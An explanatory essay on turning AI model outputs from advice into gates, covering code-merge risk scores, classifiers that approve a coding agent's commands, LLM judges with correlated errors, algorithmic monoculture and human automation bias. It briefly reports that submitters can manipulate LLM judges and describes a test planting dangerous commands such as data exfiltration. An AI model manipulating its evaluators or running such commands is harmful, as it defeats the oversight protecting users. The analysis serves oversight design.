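# AI judgments as gates: what changes when a model's output decides instead of advises

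## Advice, gates and irreversible decisions

An *advisory output* is an AI model's score, label or recommendation that a person reads before deciding. A *gate* is a step whose output lets an item proceed, or stops it, without a person deciding that case. Companies now use models as gates on code merges, on the commands that software agents execute, on insurance claims and on user accounts. Often the same model served as an adviser first. Its error rate may stay the same when it becomes a gate, but the person who used to decide each case no longer has a chance to catch an error beforehand, so someone else has to catch it after the model has decided.

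At Meta, a model gives each proposed code change a risk score, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause a severe fault for users. If the score is advice, an engineer sees it, rereads the code and decides whether to merge the change into the shared codebase. The engineer may still spot a bug in a change the model scored as safe, and can merge a harmless change despite a high score. If the score is a gate, software merges every change below a threshold and blocks every change above it. The engineer no longer decides, so the buggy change goes live and the harmless one is held up.

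Meta has used something close to the second design during code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday weekend when it restricts changes to its live systems. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that blocks any change above a set risk threshold. The engineer can rework the change, wait for the freeze to end, or send the case to a manager with a reason. Sending a case from a gate to a person or to a stronger system is called *escalation*. The gate is an additional check, and Meta's ordinary peer review still applies.

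Their test data make the remaining terms concrete. Out of 181,052 changes closed between July and early October 2023, 305 caused a severe incident. The *base rate*, the share of all incoming items that are harmful, was therefore 0.17%. A *false pass* is a harmful item that the gate lets through, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that a gate or a reviewer lets through. A *false block* is a legitimate item, person or action that the gate stops. Meta's settings block the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, 10% at an intermediate level and 50% in periods of very heavy use. For the regression model then in production, the capture rates that Abreu and colleagues report work out roughly like this:

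| Share blocked | Changes blocked | Harmful changes caught | False passes | Miss rate | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 57 | 248 | 81.3% | 8,996 |
| 10% | 18,105 | 85 | 220 | 72.1% | 18,020 |
| 50% | 90,526 | 258 | 47 | 15.4% | 90,268 |

At the weekend setting, the gate would have stopped about 158 harmless changes for each harmful one and still missed four out of five harmful changes. A language model that Meta had fine-tuned on past incidents did better, with miss rates of 73.8%, 57.7% and 11.5%. These figures come from records of changes that had already merged, so "harmless" means only that no severe incident followed. Some of the harmless changes the gate would have blocked probably contained smaller bugs that a second look would have found.

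When a score this noisy is only advice, an engineer loses a few seconds to each false alarm. If Meta had applied the weekend gate to every change in that quarter, about 9,000 false alarms would each have led to a delay or an appeal to a manager.

Base rates also vary widely between companies. At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5% of production changes led to an incident serious enough for a formal review, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). That is about thirty times Meta's rate, though the two companies define incidents differently. With a 5% base rate and the same miss rate, Meta's weekend gate would have let through about 7,400 harmful changes instead of 248.

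### The steps from advice to gate

Few organisations move a model straight from advising to deciding. Vercel, which hosts websites, began with background labels, then moved to visible labels and finally to enforcement (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*).

With *silent scoring*, the model rates every change, but the people handling the changes decide as before, without acting on the ratings. A wrong score cannot do any harm yet, and the organisation can later compare the scores with what happened.

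With *visible advice*, the person who decides sees the model's output. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, works this way by default. Its Copilot model now assesses in every review whether the change is ready to approve, but according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), this assessment alone does not count towards the approvals a change needs. A human reviewer can stop an error at any time before the merge. But Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and a reviewer who has just seen "ready to approve" is likely to read the code with that in mind.

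A *default that a person can veto* is closer to a gate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's newer system, RADAR, which handles many changes written by software bots. If such a change passes a set of fixed rules, a risk-score threshold and a review by a language model, it merges after a delay unless a person rejects it during that time. Stopping an error then depends on somebody choosing to open a change that the system has already passed.

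In a *gate with later audit*, the item goes ahead at once and a person may review it afterwards. RADAR handles some human-written changes this way. The author can ship immediately, and a colleague reviews the code once it is live. A colleague who finds a bug at that point can only revert the change. For changes that meet stricter criteria, RADAR drops the later review too, so people discover errors only through monitoring or when something breaks.

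The last step is a *gate whose decisions can't be undone*. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in "auto mode", a classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve risky commands. If the classifier mistakenly approves a command that sends confidential files to an outside server, that decision is the last chance to stop the error.

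This ordering conflates human review with reversibility, but a decision can have either without the other. Engineers can usually revert the changes that RADAR merges without human review. A person may carefully approve the wrong deletion and have no way to undo it.

Moving an output from one step to another can take only a settings change. On GitHub, an administrator can make Copilot's approval count towards the required number. If a repository requires only one approval, no second person then needs to read the change. The administrator can limit this to certain file paths, and the approval lapses if the author adds new code. Anthropic's separate review product always reports a neutral result, so it never blocks a merge by itself. But Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation also shows customers how to extract the count of serious findings and block merges on it in their own systems, so output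 that the vendor supplies as advice may be serving as a gate for the customer. Adams and colleagues describe a similar shift in their own work, from using risk models "for information" to using them "for action".

### When the human step decides nothing

A person can remain in the process but no longer affect the outcome. The leading legal case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, held instead that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law. It relied on the German court's finding that the bank refuses "in almost all cases" when it judges the score too low.

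The German court had also noticed that the bank did not have the details of how SCHUFA calculated the score, so it could not have explained the score to the applicant. The bank could hardly have checked the score either.

In British law, *Article 22A Automated processing and significant decisions* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), uses the same definition. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need the authority to override that output and confidence that nobody will penalise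 them for doing so.

Both halves of that test matter, because frequent agreement alone proves little. At Meta's base rate, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.83% of changes. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, which could mean that they have stopped reading or that most of the requests were fine. To tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, an organisation has to check how the reviewer handled the few cases the machine got wrong. Until it does, it does not know whether the machine's output is advice or a gate.

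### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People call a decision irreversible for different reasons, and the precautions differ too.

Some effects can't be undone. Once an agent has sent confidential data to an outside server, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can never be certain that the recipient did. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode put this in the same group as mass-deleting cloud storage and force-pushing, which overwrites the recorded history of a codebase. The last two are permanent only if no copy survives. A colleague who still has a deleted line of work on a laptop, for example, can restore it in minutes. By contrast, auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, since users can review those edits through version control, the system that records earlier versions.

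Other effects can be undone, but only with work that nobody wants to do. A database migration, which changes the structure of stored data, is a good example. Engineers can restore the old program quickly, but if it cannot read the new data, they also have to convert everything that users have written since. Anthropic's sample instructions for code review include this kind of change in the top severity level, which they reserve for findings that would "break behavior, leak data, or block a rollback". The same bad change is also harder to reverse at weekends, when fewer engineers are around to repair the damage, which is partly why Meta tightens its gate then.

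Other effects would be easy to undo if anyone noticed them in time. The *undo window* is the time after a decision in which someone can still reverse its effects. A bank could withdraw a mistaken refusal with one letter, but first somebody has to discover the mistake. The applicant in the SCHUFA case asked for information about her score, but the company cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which elements it used or how it weighed them. By the time an applicant proves an error, the flat may have gone to another buyer. Gates make this kind of irreversibility more common because they remove the person who might have noticed the mistake. A later audit can find an error that can still be reversed, but it cannot retrieve data that has already left the company.

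### Gates that work in one direction

A gate can automate just one of its two answers. RADAR can pass a change on its own, but when a change fails one of its checks, the system sends it to a human reviewer instead of rejecting it. The only errors that can take effect without human review are therefore false passes. False alarms still take up reviewers' time and delay changes.

The 50% row in the table above illustrates the remaining risk if a company merged the safest half of changes with no further check and had people review the rest. With the regression model's scores, 47 of the 305 harmful changes would have been in the half that nobody read. This result reflects the score alone, while a real system adds other checks, as RADAR does.

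Whether a gate automates blocks or passes also depends on what would have happened without it. Meta's freeze gate automates blocks compared with ordinary merging, but it automates passes compared with a total freeze. The company prefers to present it the second way. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024 its engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, with "minimal production impact", but gives no count of the incidents that followed.

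Letting a model approve automatically but leaving refusals to people suits code, because engineers can revert most merges. It would suit an agent's commands poorly, because an approved command can delete or leak something. In lending, the applicant's main worry is a wrongful refusal. An organisation that wants to automate only approvals or only refusals has to ask which mistakes it could still repair.

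Designers can also limit a model's authority more finely than by direction. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) used a small language model as a judge to choose among candidate answers to quiz-style questions. On a final set of 30 questions, the judge got 3 right when it could choose freely, while taking the most common answer got 6. The researchers then let the judge overrule the most common answer only if the answer it chose appeared word for word in the source documents and the common answer did not. That rule got 8 right. Thirty questions is very few, and the comparison isolates the effect of the limit less well than the paper suggests. The rule could also bring in a separately derived answer, and did so in four of the eight cases where it departed from the majority, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra answer rather than the limit on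 the judge.

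## How errors add up when no person decides each case

Suppose N items reach a gate, a share b of them are harmful, and the gate misses a share g of the harmful ones. If nobody checks what the gate passes, the number of false passes is N × b × g. If a reviewer does check, and misses a share m of the harmful items that the gate missed, the number falls to N × b × g × m. Removing the reviewer therefore multiplies false passes by 1/m. This multiplier depends only on the reviewer's miss rate, because N, b and g cancel out.

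False blocks add up the same way. If the gate stops a share f of legitimate items and a reviewer upholds a share u of those mistakes, there are N × (1 − b) × f × u false blocks with the reviewer and N × (1 − b) × f without. Removing the reviewer therefore multiplies false blocks by 1/u.

A hypothetical gate handles 100,000 items, 1% of them harmful. It misses 20% of the harmful items and blocks 2% of the legitimate ones.

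| Reviewer's error rate (m and u) | False passes with reviewer | False passes without | False blocks with reviewer | False blocks without | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 200 | 594 | 1,980 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 200 | 1,782 | 1,980 | 1.1 |

Removing the careful reviewer lets through 140 more harmful items, compared with only 20 more for the careless one. These counts depend on the base rate. If 5% of items were harmful, removing the careful reviewer would let through 700 more.

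The rate m is easy to get wrong because it applies only to harmful items that the gate missed. A reviewer who catches 70% of all harmful items may catch far fewer of these, since the cases that are easy for a person to catch tend to be easy for the gate too. A company that tests its reviewers with obvious planted errors will therefore probably measure too low an m and overestimate what it loses by removing the reviewers. Measured rates also vary widely between tasks.

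### One mistake, many cases

The formula gives averages, and a gate can have the same average as a team of people but a very different worst case. Suppose 200 users post the same harmless image, and each decision has a 2% chance of being wrong. If 200 moderators decide separately, they will wrongly remove about four posts and almost never more than ten. A gate that treats identical images identically has a 2% chance of removing all 200 posts and otherwise removes none, so the average is still four.

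Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes any post that matches. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a person wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. In January 2022 the software removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier, along with many others. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. In ordinary moderation, the same mistake might have removed only one user's post.

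How far a repeated mistake spreads depends on how many cases it affects per day and how many days pass before somebody fixes it. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported on 7 July that the bug may have led Discord, a chat platform, to wrongly ban around 8,200 accounts, or roughly 120 to 220 a day depending on when in May it began. PCWPlus' *A Discord AI-ja tévedésből rakott ki 8000 felhasználót, bocsánatot kérnek* adds that the AI-supported system had flagged harmless pictures such as spreadsheets and chessboards. A moderator reviewing each case would presumably have noticed the problem after a few such pictures.

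The formula also treats g as fixed, although people who submit items can learn what gets through. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that people can manipulate language models that evaluate their work. If submitters learned to raise g from 20% to 40% in the invented example, false passes would double to 400 without any change to the model. The base rate might also rise as more people found it worth trying to get bad items through.

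### Adding a second model

Some organisations replace the reviewer with a second model. In the formula, m is then the share of the first model's misses that the second model also misses. If the two models made errors independently, m would equal the second model's usual miss rate, and two fairly good models would together miss very few cases.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this with three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each acted as an *LLM judge*, a language model that evaluates other outputs, and picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

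If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If misses were correlated to the same degree, adding a second gate with an 8% miss rate would reduce the 200 false passes in the invented example to about 120. If the gates' misses were independent, it would reduce them to 16. Picking the better of two answers is a different task from spotting a harmful item, so the exact figures won't carry over.

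Buying the second model from another company did not help much. Among six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but by the same kind of calculation, they would have repeated slightly less than half of a leading model's errors. A weaker model might therefore be a better second check against false passes, though it would also raise many more false alarms.

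Voting has the same problem when models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Kohli summarised the models' shared errors as an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% of items right, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors.

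All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on about 29 of them. Even a company that automated only the unanimous verdicts would have had a 9% error rate on them.

Even a different type of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

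Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 questions. Once their statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so questions can look hard just because every model shares the same blind spot. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, and it grew again as they added models from other companies. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups.

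When two gates both pass a harmful item, the damage is the same whether the gates share a flaw or the item is hard to judge. The cause does affect the remedy, because a more varied set of models won't help with items that nobody can judge well.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Gates at different organisations can also share errors when they rely on the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, showed mathematically that firms can hire worse people overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate case by case than their own judgement. When firms evaluate separately, a good candidate whom one firm underrates is assessed again by the next, whereas a shared algorithm ranks that candidate equally low at every firm.

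*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines a related term, *outcome homogenization*, as the extent to which particular individuals or groups receive negative outcomes from all decision-makers. In the paper's tests on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably produced more homogenization. Sharing an underlying model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task. Two gates built on the same model may therefore reject different people, but a buyer would have to test whether they do.

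A shared gate can also be fairly arbitrary in which people it shuts out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same person. Someone rejected by one model might be accepted by another equally accurate one, but only if some organisation uses it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. But all the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

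The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The algorithms were formally advisory, but employers were unlikely to consider applicants the algorithms did not recommend, so for most rejected applicants the output worked as a gate. On average, the algorithms did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, about 10% were recommended for none. Four independent decisions at the average rate would have produced about 3%, though this comparison ignores differences in how selective the positions were. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, were recommended for none.

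Bommasani and colleagues found more repeated rejection than chance predicted for every number of applications, even after allowing for each position's actual rejection rate. They could not tell how much of this was error, because they had no separate measure of who would have done the job well. Pymetrics also contributed to the repeated rejection by reusing an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against the person throughout that period.

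For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The pattern of rejections matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to agree based on quality. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to what real applicants would face without a shared vendor.

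### How much the judge may overrule

An organisation that cannot remove its model's errors can still limit what they affect. Zhang and colleagues, whose 30-question test gave a judge's choices less authority, also ran larger tests on 500 school mathematics problems and 300 factual questions. Four trained versions of a small language model had supplied the candidate answers in advance, and every selection rule chose from the same stored set. The judge, a somewhat larger model, saw background documents for the factual questions but never the correct answers. The scores in the paper convert to these numbers of correct answers:

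| Selection rule | Mathematics (of 500) | Factual questions (of 300) | Final test (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 277 | 46 | 4 |
| Most common answer | 279 | 46 | 6 |
| Judge chooses freely | 284 | 47 | 3 |
| Restricted rule | 291 | 52 | 8 |

In the larger tests, the judge did no net harm when it chose freely. It got five more mathematics questions and one more factual question right than taking the most common answer would have, and both gains were well within chance. It had little opportunity to do more, because all the candidates agreed on 352 of the 500 mathematics problems. Free choice did worse than ignoring the judge only in the final test.

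Zhang and colleagues attribute the restricted rule's advantage entirely to what the judge may overrule. The mathematics result can't support this, because the rule did not use the judge's preference in that task. It took an answer that a separate model call had calculated and checked, and fell back on the most common answer if that failed.

The final test gives a better estimate of how much limiting the judge's authority helped. The same judge got three questions right when choosing freely and eight under the restricted rule. Taking the most common answer got six, and the restricted rule never replaced a correct common answer with a wrong one. Even if both of its gains over the most common answer came from the separately derived answers, the restricted judge alone would still have scored six. So at least three of the five additional correct answers came from limiting the judge's authority,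 though the test was so small that this difference could easily be luck.

The researchers also tried to improve the scores themselves. They divided the judge's assessment into seven parts, including logic and factual support, and combined these into a reward for training the answering model. Accuracy did not improve, and leaving out any one part changed the result by at most one question in 100. The researchers conclude that it is easier to limit a judge's *blast radius*, or how much a single wrong action can affect, than to make the judge more accurate. They also recommend recording which default answer the judge must beat, what evidence it needs to do so, and how often its overrides are right. A company could keep the same record for a gate.

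### The case for a consistent gate

The basic formula overstates the benefit of reviewers because it assumes they only remove errors. A person who decides every case can also overrule a gate that was right. If the reviewer releases a share r of the harmful items that the gate correctly stopped, false passes come to N × b × (g × m + (1 − g) × r). In the invented example, a reviewer with m = 0.9 and r = 0.05 lets through 180 items that the gate missed and 40 that it had caught, for a total of 220, compared with 200 with no reviewer.

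People are often inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators frequently contradicted themselves when comparing complex answers. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions on invented cases. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's, but the models were also much more rigid. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored whether the result was just. In experiments described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, law professor Eric Posner found that models applied one complex set of rules without a mistake, while human judges reached inconsistent results. Posner thinks this strictness may also be a weakness, since law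 students tend to be rigid in the same way.

Consistency alone can improve decisions. *Man and machine* (2026) describes research on a model trained only to predict what judges would decide. Its decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own, apparently because it removed some of the random variation in their choices. But the paper also describes a risk-assessment tool whose recommendations, used alone, produced more false alarms about reoffending than judges did.

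Language models are not always consistent either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model acting as a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time at a setting that allows random variation. The paper compares this with 81% agreement between humans in one earlier study, but that figure measures agreement between different people, so the 76% agreement between different models is the closer comparison. If a gate changes its verdict on one rerun in seven, anyone who can resubmit an item has a fair chance of getting a different answer.

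In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend even a gate that everyone shares, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 model of how sharing an algorithm can backfire. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms firms use. A candidate whom every firm ranks second loses the first job and gets the next. This argument works for hiring but less well for many other gates. A platform, for example, has no fixed number of accounts to keep open, so a mistake that several platforms share could shut more people out of all of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms bring in more information, and suggest combining several into one, though they are unsure how practical that is.

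They also argue, and this applies more widely, that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The pymetrics study demonstrates part of this. The researchers had the company rerun 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and found that every applicant would have passed at least 52. Hundreds of recruiters could not reconsider the same people without remembering them. A company that keeps its gate's inputs and old versions can also look for everyone a mistake affected, and one correction can fix all future cases.

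Somebody still has to make that correction. Meta could have stopped the removals of the Colombian cartoon by deleting a single entry from its bank, and about 210 successful appeals had already shown that the entry was wrong. Meta was not measuring how accurate its banks were under each policy. The Oversight Board recommended that it publish error rates for the banks and reassess any image whose removal is frequently overturned on appeal.

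## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

The harm from removing a reviewer depends on m, the share of a gate's misses that the reviewer would also have missed. Few organisations know their own m, but psychologists have studied for more than thirty years why people who supervise a machine miss its errors.

Researchers usually describe people's failure to catch machine errors with two terms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, against other available evidence. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system that is usually right. Researchers mostly treated these as separate problems until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single model that links both to attention. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task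 for their attention. Programmers who use a coding agent are in much the same position, because the agent's requests for permission interrupt their thinking about the program they want to build.

### Omission, commission and rare faults

An *error of commission* happens when someone acts on a wrong output even though other information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992) in which an automated checklist wrongly directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots followed it, but only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. An *error of omission* happens when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot might let the plane drift off its altitude even though the altimeter shows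 the drift.

A moderator who upholds a wrongful ban because a model recommended it makes an error of commission. Passing a harmful post because the model did not flag it is an error of omission. In the formula for a gate's errors, commissions raise u, the share of mistaken blocks that a reviewer upholds, and omissions raise m.

Some evidence suggests that errors of omission are harder to prevent than errors of commission. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. Wrong scores reduced accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. More experienced radiologists made fewer errors of commission, but radiologists at every level made similar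 numbers of omission errors. Matzen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. A reviewer can check an alarm directly, but has to search everything the machine passed to find a missed item.

A better gate makes that search less rewarding. The invented gate used earlier passes about 97,000 of its 100,000 items, and 200 of these are harmful, or about one in 490. If engineers improved the gate until it missed only 5% of harmful items, about one in 1,900 passed items would be harmful. A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless items in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti cite found that people often stop evaluating a system's output critically once they think it is highly reliable. So m probably rises as the gate improves. A company that measured m while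 its model still made frequent mistakes could badly overestimate what its reviewers catch later.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the *weak* kind, someone follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the *strong* kind, someone follows it despite knowing about that evidence. The researchers compare weak bias to negligence and attribute strong bias to excessive trust in the machine's authority. During the 2003 Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew.

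The two biases probably need different remedies. Fewer interruptions might help a programmer who approves commands without reading them, but would do little for a claims handler who reads the file, sees the mistake and still defers to the software. Both biases also require that the reviewer had access to contrary evidence. The bank in the SCHUFA case did not have the details behind the score, so following it was not really a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If a reviewer gets five seconds per case, whoever set up the review is at fault.

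### One dangerous command in a coding session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the most direct comparison between human reviewers and a gate, though Anthropic sells the gate. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

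The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
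| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which makes m about 95%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. This supports the suspicion that cases that are hard for a gate tend to be hard for people too. But with only six catches, the true share that testers catch could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 11%.

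On these figures, adding a tester behind the classifier would reduce the misses from 116 to 110, while adding the classifier behind the testers would reduce them from 910 to 110. The first estimate may overstate how much a tester would help, because the testers did not know what the classifier had decided, and a person who knows that software has already passed a command may check it less carefully.

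Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Complacency could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the beginning.

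The experiment also helps to interpret the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic now puts at 97%, compared with 93% in its earlier account. The testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands and refused 14%. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, about the same as ordinary users, then they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which means some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, they refused only 5% of dangerous commands, close to the assumed 3% for harmless ones.

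Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands, which may well be true. But users can reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or uses a method they don't want, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing.

The test was artificial, which could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had nothing to lose, and developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, but people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company built the classifier, commissioned the test and used the result to justify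 a product decision. However, the testers' score of 14% does not depend on how well Anthropic tuned its classifier, and personal stakes would have to raise that score enormously to make human review dependable.

### When the error is in plain view

Inattention might explain why a programmer approves a dangerous command, but it is a weaker explanation for why a reviewer misses an error when the evidence is right next to the machine's answer.

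Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. About half the teachers saw work with four correct answers and a fair grade of 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The rest saw work with one correct answer and a fair grade of 2, so the proposed grade was too generous. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

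A teacher who kept the proposed 5 would have been three points off. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The raw averages differ by 14%, but Goulas and colleagues estimate a 22% larger error with the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

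The label therefore has a modest effect, of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The larger problem is that teachers left much of an obvious error uncorrected, whoever they thought had made it. For a gate, the result applies mainly to wrongful refusals, which, like harsh grades, penalise people who deserved better. A reviewer may be more willing to let a refusal stand if it came from software than from a colleague.

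The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked about these beliefs only after the teachers had graded, so teachers may have adjusted their ratings of the grader's ability to match the grades they had already given.

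Monash Business School's own account, *AI blind spot*, emphasises that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most. The paper is more cautious, because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their comparison groups.

Every teacher saw a proposed grade, so the experiment can't show how much worse the wrong proposal made their grading. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, included a group that judged without AI advice in the last of their three experiments. Participants played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. The correct diagnosis depended on whether a sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave the right advice on 50 of 60 samples and the wrong advice on the other 10, which all had 60% dark and 40% light cells.

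AI advice made participants more likely to misclassify those ten samples. Those who worked alone misclassified 4% of them, and those who had the advice but no warning about its errors misclassified 35%.

More than 80% of the participants with AI advice later said they had detected errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed the AI in about a third of the cases where it was wrong. An organisation therefore can't treat its reviewers' general scepticism about a system as evidence that they will catch its individual mistakes.

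### Reviewers who overrule the machine

Other researchers have found much less deference. Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, in the Lancaster University study *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Each face came with a verdict on whether it was real, which was said to come from either an AI or other people. Half of the verdicts were right. On average, participants agreed with 48.4 of the 80 verdicts when they thought the source was an AI and 46.9 when they thought it was human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

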